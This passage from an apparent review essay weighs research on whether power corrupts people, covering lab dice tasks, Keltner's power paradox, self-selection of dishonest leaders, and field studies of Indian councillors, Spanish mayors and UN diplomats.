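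Pitesa and Thau (2013), in *Masters of the universe*, studied how power and accountability affect investment decisions made with other people's money under moral hazard, where the person taking a risk does not bear its full cost. Across three studies, power made self-serving decisions more likely. Holding people accountable for how they made a decision, rather than for its outcome, made self-serving decisions less common and curbed the harmful effect of power.

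A fund manager might bet her clients' savings on a risky share because she will get a bonus if it rises. If her boss judges her by the outcome, she looks clever when the share rises, but if she has to explain her procedure, she must justify the bet even when it pays off. Having to explain her procedure makes someone more likely to notice her real motive, so it raises d, the chance of detection in the formula.

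It could also raise c, if she feels ashamed while working out what she will say to her boss. To tell the difference, researchers could have some decision-makers write a justification they know nobody will read. If they became less selfish too, fear of exposure could not be the whole explanation.

Experiments have so far shown that accountability reduces selfish decisions, not that it reduces lying, and its effect on lying could be different. A manager who has to justify a selfish decision has a new reason to lie, because she needs to make it look good for the group. If she took less but lied about why she took it, her behavior would still count as an improvement in these experiments.

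Ordinary contact with a subordinate may not be enough to stop people from exploiting them. In *Hierarchy, Coercion, and Exploitation*, Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah (2012) had a senior and a junior player interact over a series of periods. The seniors repeatedly tried to use their power to exploit the juniors, even though they would face the same person in the next period.

Threatening to remove a leader might backfire. In *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it*, Wisse, Rus and colleagues (2022) argue that leaders who fear losing power may grab its benefits while they still can, especially where people compete fiercely. If they are right, deterrence depends on more than the size of the penalty, because a minister who expects to be sacked next month whatever she does has little to lose by enriching herself now.

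### Moral identity

Psychologists use the term "moral identity" for how central moral traits are to a person's view of herself. In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) proposed that feeling powerful makes people more self-interested only if their moral identity is weak, and less self-interested if it is strong. They tested this in a survey of working adults and in a laboratory experiment.

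The second half of the proposal, that power makes people with a strong moral identity less selfish, is important for separating the effect of penalties from that of conscience. If power only removed penalties, people with a weak moral identity would start to misbehave, while those with a strong one would have no reason to behave better than they did without power. If power does make people with a strong moral identity less selfish, it must have some other effect, such as making them think more about their own values.

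DeCelles and colleagues found that people with a strong moral identity were less likely to act in their own interest. Bendahan and colleagues cite their work as showing that people with a weak moral identity tended to be more selfish when they had power. Surprisingly, honesty did not protect the leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' own game. A questionnaire on honesty may measure something different from moral identity, or character may matter more when power is mainly a feeling than when a leader can collect 150 extra points by ticking a box.

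Other research also finds that power affects leaders differently. *Leader power and leader self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2010) reports two experiments and a survey in which power determined how strongly leaders followed their own beliefs and outside cues, but did not by itself determine whether they served themselves or the group. *Leader Self-Concept and Self-Interested Behavior* reports an experiment and a survey in which the effect of power depended on how leaders saw themselves. A review, *Serving the Self From the Seat of Power* (Williams, 2014), concludes that power makes self-focused goals more likely to lead to selfish behaviour.

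These findings suggest that power amplifies people's traits and goals more than they suggest that it loosens morals in general. But experimenters can assign power at random, not beliefs or moral identity. Someone with a strong moral identity may also be more religious, or have a job in which selfishness is easier to spot, and any of these differences could be restraining her.

### Power as a responsibility

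An experimenter can, however, change how people think about the power they have. *Construal of power as opportunity or responsibility* (Scholl, Ellemers and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on two ways of seeing the same position. A head teacher who sees her power as an opportunity thinks about what she is free to do with the school's budget. If she sees it as a responsibility, she feels just as powerful but thinks about what the pupils need that only she can provide.

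Scholl and colleagues expect that people who see power as an opportunity will pursue their current goal directly, while people who see it as a responsibility will also consider whether the goal is worth pursuing and whom it benefits. They argue that seeing power as an opportunity is probably the default in Western countries, where researchers have run many of the experiments. If so, some well-known effects of power may come from seeing it as an opportunity rather than from power itself. According to their review, a sense of responsibility changes how powerful people take risks, take advice and share resources.

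Giurge and colleagues argue that the experiments in this research suffer from demand effects, and that surveys can't show whether a sense of responsibility comes before power or after it.

Even without those problems, the word "responsibility" covers both conscience and penalties. A responsible head teacher may feel that she owes something to her pupils, which raises c. But parents and inspectors will also blame her if money goes missing, which raises d or L. An experiment would separate the two only if nobody could ever trace a participant's decision back to them.

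Responsibility does not always favour honesty either. A head teacher who feels responsible for her school might inflate its attendance figures to save it from closure. She would gain little, and would probably take less than her share in a dictator game. Giurge and colleagues note that in Overbeck and Park's work, leaders with conflicting responsibilities tended to favour the organisation. A sense of responsibility could therefore make a leader less selfish but more willing to lie, and a game in which she only divides money would not measure her willingness to lie.

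## Who rises to power: the power paradox and self-selection

Experimenters usually assign power at random. In ordinary life, people compete for power and others, such as employers and voters, decide who gets it, so leaders may differ from everyone else before they gain power. Keltner believes that they start out unusually considerate and that power then makes them behave worse. The rival explanation is self-selection: if dominant or dishonest people get power more often, leaders will behave worse than others even if power has no effect on them.

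### The two halves of the power paradox

Keltner (2016), in *The Power Paradox*, argues that groups give power to people who improve the lives of others, but that having power makes those people impulsive and they lose the social skills that earned it. He adds that they eventually lose their power as a result. This is a separate claim, since an inconsiderate boss may keep her job for decades.

*A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power* (Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2008) develops the first half in more detail. It argues that a would-be leader can't rely on strength alone, because weaker apes and humans can form alliances against a stronger one. She has to win support by advancing the group's interests. Once she has power, the group restrains her through gossip and her reputation. People also restrain themselves by keeping a modest view of their own power.

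Suppose a walking club needs someone to plan its trips, and the members choose a woman who remembers which of them can't manage hills. If she starts picking routes that suit only her, they grumble to each other and stop turning up. The model fits this club well because the members choose the planner and can abandon her. It fits less well when head office appoints a manager, who has to please head office rather than his staff.

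The second half of the paradox rests on approach-inhibition theory. Keltner and colleagues (2003) linked reduced power to more attention to other people's interests, so part of what people lose when they gain power may be a watchfulness they needed when they depended on others.

The paradox therefore doesn't require any change of character. If the walkers elect their planner for five years and can't remove her, she may stop asking about hills because she no longer needs their votes. The penalty L in the earlier formula included losing the members' support, and a secure position removes that part of the penalty. To find out whether power had changed her, we would need to compare how she treated people whose support she never needed, such as the waiters at the club dinner, before and after she won.

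Keltner defines power as the capacity to make a difference in the world through behaviour that enhances other people's lives. By this definition, people who help others have power almost automatically, and a warlord who controls a town's food supply may have none. Testing whether considerate people rise to power requires a definition that leaves consideration out, such as control over resources.

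Keltner rejects the view, which he traces to Machiavelli, that power is essentially force and fraud. He points out that this view can't explain the end of apartheid or the influence of a great novel. These examples show that people can gain influence without coercion, but they don't show that coercion fails. In an interview for Hidden Brain's *The Perils of Power*, Keltner accepted that a coercive, Machiavellian strategy works in certain contexts.

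### Do groups choose considerate people?

Keltner and colleagues cite a study of a children's summer camp in which the more outgoing and socially dynamic children became leaders. They also describe an experiment in which 48 fraternity members teased one another in groups of four. Their peers saw the more playful and engaging teasers as more powerful, whether those teasers were new or established members. But the men already held their positions when the researchers watched them tease, and popular people find it easier to tease playfully.

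In 2001, Anderson and colleagues followed members of a fraternity, a sorority and a mixed student residence as the groups formed, and had them rate how influential, prominent and respected the others were. In the fraternity and the sorority, extraverted members gained more standing as the hierarchies took shape.

Extraversion is a poor measure of concern for others, though, because it includes assertiveness as well as sociability and cheerfulness. Kim and Guinote, who argue that domineering people rise, treat dominance as a facet of extraversion, so the same result could support either side. Testing Keltner's claim would require measuring kindness separately from confidence.

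The ratings also mix power with status. The studies show that lively people become prominent among their peers, but they don't show that considerate people gain control over resources.

### The biscuit study

The study most often retold as evidence for the second half of the paradox is one that Keltner ran early in his career. He described it in an interview, *The science behind why power corrupts* (Keltner, 2016). The researchers brought three students together to write policies for their university and put one of them, picked at random, in charge. Halfway through, the researchers brought in a plate of five chocolate chip cookies. Each student took one, and all the groups left the last cookie on the plate because nobody likes to take the last piece of food. The leader took the fourth cookie about two-thirds of the time. The researchers later coded the videotapes and found that leaders were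 also more likely to eat with their mouths open and drop crumbs.

If leadership made no difference, the leader would take the fourth cookie a third of the time. A rate of two-thirds is more convincing the more groups there are. Chance alone would produce a rate at least that high about one time in ten with six groups, but about one time in 5,000 with 30.

Nobody can now settle the matter, because the researchers never published the study and the data are lost. Johnson (2021), in *Is the story of the fourth cookie true*, asked about it on an online forum, and another user answered with a summary of a 2019 blog post. According to this second-hand but specific account, the story can be traced no further than an unpublished 1998 manuscript by Ward and Keltner, which Keltner and colleagues cited in their 2003 review. Ward had the details, and Keltner lost touch with him.

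Some details also conflict. The user noted that a graph in the 2003 review shows powerful men eating fewer cookies than powerless men, the opposite of what the text describes. Keltner has sometimes remembered four cookies and sometimes five. Gizmodo's *Cookie-Based Research Suggests Powerful People Are Sloppier Eaters* gives the number as four, as does a graduation speech by the author Michael Lewis, who said the leaders took the extra cookie with "incredible consistency". The number matters because with four cookies the leader would be taking the last one in front of everybody, which is much ruder.

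The review gave people a respectable source to cite for the story. The blog Bakadesuyo, for example, cites the review, and a reader could easily conclude that a journal had vetted the experiment itself.

A later experiment, in which two people shared three cookies, was published in a paper called *Legitimacy Crisis?*. According to results quoted by other contributors to Johnson's discussion, participants with high power ate 1.03 cookies on average and those with low power ate 0.68 (p = .03). But the difference depended on whether participants had heard a reason for the unequal roles. When they had heard no reason, those with high power averaged 1.27 cookies and those with low power 0.45. When they had heard one, the averages were 0.90 and 0.77, which is not a significant difference.

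That pattern doesn't fit well with the proposal by Lammers and colleagues that powerful people make exceptions for themselves because they feel entitled to their position. Giving a reason for the roles should have made the power seem more deserved, and so led to more eating rather than less. In any case, eating an extra cookie in full view is not deception.

Keltner also cites workplace research in which people in positions of power committed three of every four rude acts. The research compares people who rose to power with people who did not, so it can't show that rising made them rude.

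### How selection can look like corruption

In a hypothetical firm of 1,000 employees, gaining power changes nobody's behaviour. Two hundred of the employees are ruthless, and 60% of them cheat on their expenses, compared with 20% of the other 800. The firm promotes 50 people from each group, so a ruthless employee has a one in four chance of promotion and anyone else has a one in 16 chance.

Among the 100 leaders, 30 ruthless people and 10 others cheat, or 40%. Among the remaining 900, 90 ruthless people and 150 others cheat, or 27%. The leaders would have cheated just as much before they gained power, but a researcher who compared the two groups would find that leaders cheat 1.5 times as often as their staff, and might conclude that power corrupts.

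If the researcher could identify ruthless people perfectly, the gap would disappear, because ruthless leaders cheat exactly as often as ruthless staff. But questionnaires are imperfect. Suppose hers misclassifies one person in five.

| Questionnaire result | Leaders who cheat | Other staff who cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Ruthless | 26 of 50 (52%) | 102 of 270 (38%) |
| Not ruthless | 14 of 50 (28%) | 138 of 630 (22%) |

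Leaders still look worse in both rows, even though power did not change them, because the questionnaire's mistakes are not evenly spread. Of the 50 leaders classed as not ruthless, 10 really are ruthless, compared with only 30 of the 630 staff classed the same way. A gap that remains after adjusting for personality may therefore still be due to personality.

Selection can also hide corruption. Suppose the firm promotes only people from the more scrupulous 800, roughly as the first half of Keltner's paradox predicts, and power raises their rate of cheating from 20% to 30%. Of the remaining 900 employees, 29% cheat, so leaders and staff look almost identical even though power has made the leaders less honest. If Keltner is right about who rises, comparisons of leaders with their subordinates will understate how much power corrupts.

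Researchers could separate these possibilities by testing people before any of them has power. For example, they could give every candidate for a promotion a private-report task, then repeat it a year later with both the winners and the losers. If power corrupts considerate people, the winners should start out more honest than the losers and become less honest. If self-selection explains everything, the winners should start out less honest than the losers and stay about the same.

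### Dominance, position and cheating

Kim and Guinote (2022) tried to separate dominance from power in five studies with 1,366 participants. They measured dominance by how far people agreed with statements such as "Others know it is better to let me have my way", and prestige by how much respect people felt they had. The table gives the correlations of dominance and power with misconduct in each study.

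| Study | Misconduct measured | Dominance | Power | Source of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inflated dice scores | .26 | – | Not studied |
| 2 | Lying about a virtual die | .22 | .17 | Participants' own jobs |
| 3 | Excusing dishonest behaviour | .22 | −.15 | A role assigned at random |
| 4 | Claiming unsolved puzzles | .18 | .08 | The recall task |
| 5 | Breaking Covid-19 rules | .14 | .09 | Participants' own jobs |

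Dominance had a positive, statistically significant correlation with misconduct in every study, but the correlations were modest. Even the largest means that dominance accounts for less than 7% of the variation in misconduct. Prestige had no significant correlation with misconduct in any study.

In Study 1, 204 students rolled a die twice in private and received raffle tickets equal to the total they reported. Honest students would report an average total of 7. Students one standard deviation higher in dominance reported totals about half a point higher, after adjustment for age, gender and prestige.

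Study 2 examined power in 179 employed adults in Europe. Kim and Guinote classed 65 of them as powerful because they supervised others and were not near the bottom of their organisation. Everyone threw a virtual die five times, and a total of 14 or more would qualify them for another study that paid well for the time it took. The throws always totalled 12, so the researchers knew who had lied. Sixty-three people lied, including 46% of the powerful participants and 29% of the rest (percentages calculated from the published correlation).

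Power predicted cheating when Kim and Guinote adjusted only for age and gender (p = .029). When they added dominance and prestige, power was no longer significant at the usual threshold (p = .082), but dominance was (p = .004). They took this to support the idea that powerful people cheat more because dominant people are overrepresented among them.

But the coefficient for power fell only from .360 to .299, about a sixth, so most of the link between power and cheating remained. The p-value crossed the significance threshold largely because it was already close to it. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining coefficient runs from about −.04 to .64, so the data are compatible both with no effect of power and with an effect larger than the original estimate.

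The fall was small because the powerful participants were only slightly more dominant than the others, averaging 3.50 on the seven-point scale against 3.18. Even if dominance strongly affects cheating, a difference this small can't explain most of a 17-point gap in the rate of lying. Other traits that Kim and Guinote did not measure might explain the rest, or the dominance questionnaire might have missed some of the relevant differences, as in the imaginary firm.

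Adjusting for dominance could also remove part of the effect of power itself, because people answered the questionnaire after they had got their jobs. An assistant who becomes head of her department may find that others now let her have her way, so her dominance score rises because of her position.

Because holding power might itself raise dominance, Kim and Guinote measured dominance about a week before assigning power at random in Studies 3 and 4. In Study 3, 141 students worked in pairs as the manager and the assistant of an art gallery. The managers chose the assistants' tasks and evaluated them, and the evaluations determined how much the assistants could win in vouchers. The researchers had planned to measure cheating on puzzles, but they found in a pilot that students strongly opposed lying on university premises. They instead asked how far participants agreed with excuses for bad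 behaviour, such as the view that short-cuts are fine if they harm nobody else.

The managers made fewer excuses than the assistants, though the difference was only borderline significant (p = .052, or p = .038 after adjustment for dominance and prestige). Lord Acton would have expected the opposite. The result concerns attitudes rather than conduct, however. The managers had also been told that their skills had earned them the role, which gave them status as well as power, and Kim and Guinote suggest that this made them feel responsible.

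The same study offers some evidence that dominant people want power. Among assistants, the more dominant students enjoyed the role less and thought it suited them less (p < .001), though their average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale, at 4.76 out of 7 compared with 5.85 for the less dominant. This evidence is indirect, since someone can be less happy as an assistant without wanting to be the manager. Among managers, dominance was associated with liking the role more (p = .027), but the published averages for the more and less dominant groups are nearly identical, at 5.39 and 5.40.

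In Study 4, 178 British adults did the recall task and then claimed 10 pence for each of six puzzles they said they had solved, three of which were impossible. High power made no significant difference to false claims (p = .40), while dominance predicted them (p = .046). When the researchers adjusted for how motivated people were to do well, dominance was no longer significant (p = .088), and its coefficient fell from .162 to .139. The p-value for power also rose above .05 in Study 2, so the two results should be judged by the same standard, and it is better not to dismiss either.

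Study 5 surveyed 664 members of local Facebook groups in a large European city about how closely they had followed lockdown rules in spring 2020 and how closely they planned to follow them afterwards. Supervisors reported breaking the rules slightly more than other employees. As in Study 2, the link between power and rule-breaking was statistically significant at first (p = .035) but not after the researchers added dominance and prestige to the analysis (p = .073), although the coefficient fell only a little, from .121 to .103.

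More dominant supervisors broke more lockdown rules, while dominance made no difference among employees without power. The formal test of whether power amplified the effect of dominance fell just short of significance (p = .053), and Kim and Guinote found no such pattern when they pooled Studies 2 to 5. Breaking lockdown rules is also not necessarily dishonest.

The better argument for self-selection comes from comparing the studies. Power was associated with more misconduct in the two studies of people's real jobs, but not in the two that assigned power at random. We would expect this pattern if power did not corrupt people, but people prone to misconduct were more likely to gain it. But the assigned power was also much weaker, which matters because a student who runs an imaginary gallery for an hour has less opportunity to change than a manager who has run a department for ten years.

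### Are rule-breakers given power?

Self-selection makes leaders less honest only if dishonest people seek power more or receive it more readily. *How norm violations shape social hierarchies* (Stamkou, van Kleef and colleagues, 2016) reviews earlier experiments on whether observers grant power to people who break rules. In 2011, van Kleef and colleagues found that people who violated norms seemed more powerful than people who followed them, apparently because they looked free to do as they liked. But observers may not give power to someone just because that person looks powerful.

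In 2012, van Kleef and colleagues tested whom people would give power to. An actor either stole coffee from the experimenter's desk or took some after being invited to. Participants gave the thief more power, but only when he offered them coffee too.

This result fits the reciprocal influence model fairly well, since the participants rewarded someone who had served their interests. But it also exposes a weakness in the model's more optimistic reading, because a group may reward people for helping its members without caring whether they are honest with outsiders. A sales team, for example, might promote a colleague who lies to customers and shares the commission. Dishonest people could therefore still rise even if the first half of Keltner's paradox is true.

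Stamkou and colleagues then ran 14 studies with 1,704 participants, who read about or watched someone who followed or broke a norm. The rule-breakers arrived late for a meeting, for instance, or talked loudly in a library, and in most cases they also declared that rules were there to be broken. Overall, participants were less willing to give power to rule-breakers than to people who followed the rules.

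People who already ranked high were the least willing to promote a rule-breaker. Stamkou and colleagues suggest that these people wanted to protect a hierarchy that suited them. The effect appeared when high rank was a lasting characteristic, which the researchers measured by people's sense of power, their social class or the relative length of their fingers, taken as a sign of exposure to testosterone before birth. It did not appear among people who had just been assigned a high rank in the study.

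Senior people decide on promotions in most firms, so these findings suggest that open rule-breakers face an obstacle. They don't show the same for people who cheat in secret, because an employee who quietly inflates his results may look like the best candidate. We also can't infer much about voters from refusals in a hypothetical case, and some evidence suggests that dishonest politicians are more likely to win re-election.

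### Do disagreeable people get ahead?

Much of the research above is based on people who already have power, or on questions about imaginary candidates. Anderson et al. (2020) came closer to an ideal test. In two studies, they measured how disagreeable (selfish, combative and manipulative) people were before their careers began, then assessed how much power the same people had at work about 14 years later.

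Disagreeable people had gained no more power than others, while extraverts had gained more. At work, disagreeable people were more aggressive and domineering, which helped them gain power, but they were also less generous, which made it harder. These two effects cancelled out.

This finding counts against the simplest version of self-selection, in which nasty people are more likely to gain power. It does not contradict Kim and Guinote, because a person can be forceful without being selfish, and forcefulness did help people gain power. It also counts against Keltner's view, because if groups reliably granted power to people who care about others, disagreeable people should have ended up with less of it, and they did not. However, Anderson and colleagues measured personality rather than honesty, so a charming liar would have counted as agreeable.

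## Officials, employees and the wealthy outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely decide who gets power, so they compare people who hold it with people who don't, or wait for a government to change the rules for officials. Comparing new officials with experienced ones can suggest whether office changes people, and a change in enforcement can show how much penalties had restrained officials' misconduct. Comparing managers with their staff, or rich people with poor ones, can show that the groups differ but usually not why.

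### Village councillors in West Bengal

The closest field test of how honesty changes after people gain power comes from West Bengal, India. In *Time in Office and the Changing Gender Gap in Dishonesty*, Chaudhuri, Iversen and colleagues (2022) had 400 village councillors each throw a die 30 times out of sight and paid them 5 rupees for every six they reported. Honest reports would average five sixes per councillor.

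The councillors have power in the sense that they control resources other people value. A council serves around 10,000 people, looks after roads and irrigation canals, and identifies who should benefit from the government's anti-poverty programmes.

West Bengal held council elections in 2018, but disputes delayed the official results until September. The researchers interviewed the councillors in September and October, before the new councils took over. The 195 first-time winners had therefore won power but not yet used it, while the other 205 councillors had served at least one term. A draft of *Time in Office and the Changing Gender Gap in Dishonesty* (Chaudhuri, Iversen and colleagues, 2021) gives the averages for each group. The last column below shows how often councillors reported a six after throwing something else, estimated with the earlier formula for private-report tasks.

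| Group | Councillors | Average sixes reported | Other throws reported as sixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New women | 111 | 7.5 | 10% |
| New men | 84 | 7.9 | 12% |
| Experienced women | 90 | 9.2 | 17% |
| Experienced men | 115 | 7.9 | 12% |

All four groups overreported slightly. In the published article, Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that women enter office more honest than men, but that there is no such gap among experienced councillors.

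The evidence that women report more sixes with experience is reasonably strong. In the draft, experienced women reported 2.3 more sixes than new women after adjustment for age, education, land, party and other characteristics, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 4. The evidence that men don't change is weaker. Experienced men reported 1.0 more sixes than new men after the same adjustment, with an interval from about 0.9 fewer to 2.9 more, so experience may have affected men nearly as much as women.

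The draft describes the difference between these two changes as statistically significant, but the estimate in its table is 1.31 with a standard error of 1.03, which is not significant. The gap between new women and new men was also not significant in the draft, but the published version reports it as significant. The result for women is therefore better supported than the contrast between women and men.

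Chaudhuri and colleagues defend using a dice task, in which people can overreport rolls for a few extra rupees, to study corruption by citing research in which people who overreported also misbehaved elsewhere. Milkmen in Delhi who cheated in such a task added more water to their milk, and French passengers who cheated were more likely to dodge fares. They also cite a study of Indian villages that found more administrative lapses and losses from public programmes under female council heads than under male ones, but only in the women's first year. If women became more corrupt in office, one might expect those losses to grow. The two findings can both be right, since lapses can come from inexperience rather than dishonesty, but the dice reports are a poor guide to how well a village's money is managed.

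### Experienced councillors who were on their way out

*Selecting the Best of Us?* (Chaudhuri, Iversen and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on the same data, cautions that the comparison is between two different groups, new and experienced councillors, rather than the same people over time. The groups entered politics under different conditions. Among the women, 94% of the newcomers belonged to the state's ruling party, compared with 71% of those with experience. The researchers adjusted for party, but could not adjust for everything that might lead a different sort of person to stand in 2018.

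A less obvious problem is that the experienced councillors' higher reports seem to have come from those who were leaving office. Of the 205 experienced councillors, 161 were leaving and 44 had won re-election. A later paper by Chaudhuri and colleagues, *Selecting the “best”?* (2025), looks at incoming councillors alone, and its appendix gives separate figures for those who had served before. Re-elected councillors claimed an average of 7.7 sixes and first-timers 7.8 (p = .94). Combining these figures with the earlier ones suggests that the departing councillors claimed about 8.7.

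This means that the finding about women in office rests almost entirely on women who were leaving. But it doesn't show that experience is harmless for people who stay, because women were the group whose honesty seemed to change, and only 27% of the re-elected councillors, about 13 people, were women.

Departing councillors have less reputation to protect and may resent having lost. Voters or parties may also have dropped the less honest councillors, which would make those who left look worse than newcomers even if nobody had changed. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested whether councillors' plans for a future in politics explained the results and found no sign that they did.

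In Indian village politics, the state reserves some council seats for women and disadvantaged groups and rotates these reservations between elections, which often bars sitting councillors from standing again. Councillors who leave because of the rotation haven't been rejected by anyone. Comparing new women councillors with only the experienced women whom the rotation had barred would therefore remove much of the doubt about which councillors leave, though not the doubt about who stood in which year.

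### Less fear or less conscience?

Chaudhuri and colleagues used several other games to look for reasons why experience in office might have made the women less honest. In one, councillors could stake any part of 100 rupees on an even chance of tripling it. New women councillors staked about 9.5 rupees less than new men, while experienced women staked almost exactly as much as experienced men. In games that measured generosity and trustworthiness, experienced women did not differ significantly from new ones. In the published article, Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute the women's dishonesty mainly to a greater willingness to take risks and to stronger political networks.

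Risk is a possible explanation for the cheating because the women may have felt some risk even though nobody could prove that anyone cheated. An honest person would throw nine or more sixes only about one time in 20, so a new councillor might worry that reporting nine would make the interviewer suspicious. If that worry fades with experience, she will report more sixes even though she minds lying as much as before.

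The unchanged generosity fits this reading, since it suggests that the women still cared about other people. It is not decisive, because concern for others is different from guilt about lying, which no game in the study measured. Cautious people may also happen to be scrupulous. Still, the evidence favours less fear over less conscience as the explanation, whereas people who quote Lord Acton usually mean that power weakens conscience.

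Chaudhuri (2022), in *Is there a gender gap in corruption?*, adds that the pattern came from councillors who entered politics with weak networks. He takes this as a sign that people need connections before they can act dishonestly. Connections help with taking a bribe, because someone has to offer it, but it is harder to see why anyone would need them to lie about a die roll. Perhaps these women instead gained a familiarity with local politics that other councillors had picked up at home.

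The researchers also asked councillors whether various corrupt acts were acceptable, such as a politician giving a government job to a less qualified relative. In the draft, experienced councillors of both sexes condemned such acts more than new ones did, but the 2020 paper, which used the same survey, found no significant difference. Combined with the women's dice reports, the draft's result looks like moral hypocrisy, but it is weak evidence because it depends on which adjustments the researchers make. Councillors with a few years' practice may also know what an interviewer wants to hear.

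### Politicians and the people who elect them

The 2020 paper also tests two views of why politicians might be dishonest. It associates George Bernard Shaw with the view that politics attracts scoundrels, and Lord Acton with the view that people enter politics no worse than anyone else and are then corrupted by power. To compare the two, Chaudhuri and colleagues gave the same tasks to 100 ordinary citizens from the same villages.

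The citizens reported 10.2 sixes on average, new councillors 7.7 and experienced councillors 8.5. This means the citizens falsely reported about 21% of their other throws as sixes, roughly twice the rate of the new councillors. The new councillors' lower rate fits the first half of Keltner's power paradox, in which groups give power to considerate people. The rise among experienced councillors fits the second half, subject to all the reservations above.

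It also provides a real example of selection hiding corruption. The new councillors' results suggest that the experienced councillors may have been even more honest when they started. Someone who compared experienced councillors only with voters would miss this, because they would find the councillors more honest (8.5 sixes against 10.2) and might conclude that power makes people more honest.

The comparison with citizens also has a weakness, because the researchers typically met politicians in the council office and citizens at home or in their shops. A newly elected councillor met in the building where she is about to start work has a strong reason to make a good impression, which could lower her reports even if she is no more honest than her neighbours.

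The evidence above doesn't separate the effect of holding office from the effect of wanting it. Comparing election winners with losers helps, because both wanted office. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe such a study by Fisman and colleagues (2014), who used the asset declarations that Indian candidates for higher office must file. In four states known for corruption, winners' wealth grew significantly faster each year than that of runners-up. This is good evidence that office makes people richer, and the researchers suspect that politicians were exploiting their positions. But it can't show that winners became less scrupulous, because runners-up had no contracts to award and might have done the same with the same opportunities.

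Most council decisions also involve more than one person. *Dishonesty concessions in teams* (Basu, Chau and colleagues, 2024) studies dishonesty among local politicians in India who work in teams, which is closer to how a council spends money than a test in which one person rolls a die alone.

### Spanish mayors and re-election

If dishonest politicians are better at keeping power, the average honesty of people in office will fall over time, even if no individual changes. In *Eliciting preferences for truth-telling in a survey of politicians*, Janezic and Gallego (2020) looked for evidence of this in Spain.

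Janezic and Gallego surveyed 816 mayors, who first said how interested they were in receiving a detailed report of the results. At the end of the survey, each mayor flipped a coin to find out whether they would get the report. So many claimed to have won that a large proportion must have lied. Women and men were equally likely to lie, and members of the two major parties lied more than other mayors. Mayors who told the truth were less likely to win re-election.

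Everyone in the study was already a mayor, so it can't show whether holding office had changed them. Its evidence on power is the link between reporting heads and re-election, which is hard to interpret because many of the mayors who reported heads really did flip heads.

Suppose a third of mayors would lie if their coin landed tails. All of them report heads, as do half of the honest two-thirds, so two-thirds of mayors report heads and only half of those would lie. Everyone who reports tails is honest. The difference in re-election rates between mayors who report heads and mayors who report tails will therefore be only half the difference between those who would lie and those who wouldn't.

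Mayors who reported heads were 8 percentage points more likely to be re-elected. Under the assumption above, this would mean that liars had a large advantage of 16 points. But that analysis included mayors who didn't run again and so couldn't win. Among the 627 who did run, the gap was 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 14. So there is no firm evidence that voters keep liars in office, but the estimate fell only a little and a real advantage remains quite possible.

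Even a solid link between lying and winning elections would not show what causes it. Voters may like a trait that goes along with lying, such as ambition. Mayors who badly want the detailed report on the survey have more reason to lie to get it, and they may also campaign harder.

### Diplomats who could ignore parking tickets

Most positions of power bring both control over others and protection from punishment. Until 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York were immune from enforcement of the city's parking rules but had no control over anything New Yorkers needed. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) used the diplomats' parking records to study how officials behave when the law isn't enforced against them.

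Fisman and Miguel found that diplomats in New York from countries with a reputation for corruption ran up significantly more unpaid parking violations. In 2002, the authorities gained the right to confiscate offenders' diplomatic plates, and unpaid violations dropped sharply. Fisman and Miguel conclude that both norms and enforcement matter.

A heavy enough penalty can make people with different consciences behave alike, as with the two promoted colleagues in the earlier example. The drop in 2002 is the best field evidence that removing penalties can change how officials behave without changing their values, since diplomats in the same city and the same job behaved very differently once they faced penalties. The study also suggests that penalties are not all that matters, because some diplomats parked legally even when none of them faced penalties.

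Fisman and Miguel say that only norms constrained the diplomats before 2002, which may be a little too strong. A foreign ministry could reprimand its staff for embarrassing the country, and ministries in less corrupt countries may be more inclined to do so. Part of what looks like conscience could therefore be fear of a reprimand.

The drop in unpaid violations in 2002 could mean that diplomats parked illegally less often or that they paid more of their tickets. A violation counts as unpaid only if a diplomat both parks illegally and ignores the ticket, so either change would lower the count.

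*Cultures of Corruption*, an earlier version of Fisman and Miguel's paper, reports that the differences between countries persisted over time. If impunity eventually removed everyone's scruples, diplomats from the less corrupt countries should have come to break the rules as often as the rest. The persistence suggests that they didn't, although all of them could still have become somewhat worse by similar amounts. The earlier version also reports more violations by officials from countries where people viewed the United States less favourably. People may find it easier to break rules when they don't much like those who made them, which resembles the argument that power weakens restraint by distancing people from others.

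The study covers rule-breaking rather than lying, and it shows how people behave when they lose impunity, not when they gain power. A newly promoted official instead faces fewer penalties than before, and may take years to notice how much she can get away with.

### Managers who stray and managers who stay silent

Research on employees mostly relies on surveys. In *Power increases infidelity among men and women*, Lammers, Stoker and colleagues surveyed 1,561 professionals. Those with more power were more likely to have been unfaithful to a partner and more likely to intend to be. The link was about as strong for women as for men. Greater confidence in attracting partners statistically accounted for the link.

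That explanation has little to do with honesty. A manager who thinks more people would sleep with her sees more opportunities, so the gain G in the earlier formula rises while her penalties and her conscience stay the same. The survey can't confirm this explanation, since confident people may be more likely both to win promotion and to have affairs. It also measured infidelity rather than lying, although an affair usually involves deceiving someone. Some powerful people may only have been franker about their affairs, which would make them look less honest on this measure.

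Stapel was a co-author, but Tilburg University labelled this paper as not fraudulent, so its problems are the ordinary ones of a survey taken at a single point in time.

Employees can also be complicit in dishonesty by ignoring it. In *Hierarchical Rank and Principled Dissent* (2017), Kennedy and Anderson analysed survey answers from more than 11,000 US federal employees. More powerful employees were less likely to perceive wrongdoing and less likely to report it. Kennedy and Anderson argue that people with high rank identify more with their organisation and so see its practices as more ethical.

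Noticing wrongdoing and reporting it are separate steps, and it matters which one power affects. In a hypothetical agency, 20 of every 100 junior employees notice wrongdoing, compared with 10 of every 100 senior employees, and half of those who notice it in each group report it. The senior employees report half as much because fewer of them notice wrongdoing, although those who do are just as likely to report it.

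The removal of penalties does not easily explain this result. Junior employees have more to fear from retaliation, so if fear were the main influence, senior employees should report more wrongdoing than juniors, but they report less. Identification with the organisation is a more plausible explanation, and Kennedy and Anderson found support for it in two further experiments that varied people's rank.

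Other explanations could account for part of the survey result. Staff hide misconduct from their bosses, so a senior manager may see less of it even if she looks for it. She may also be able to stop it without filing a report. If the survey asked only whether officials had reported a theft, one who sacked the thief but filed no report and one who ignored the theft would both answer no.

### Seven studies of social class

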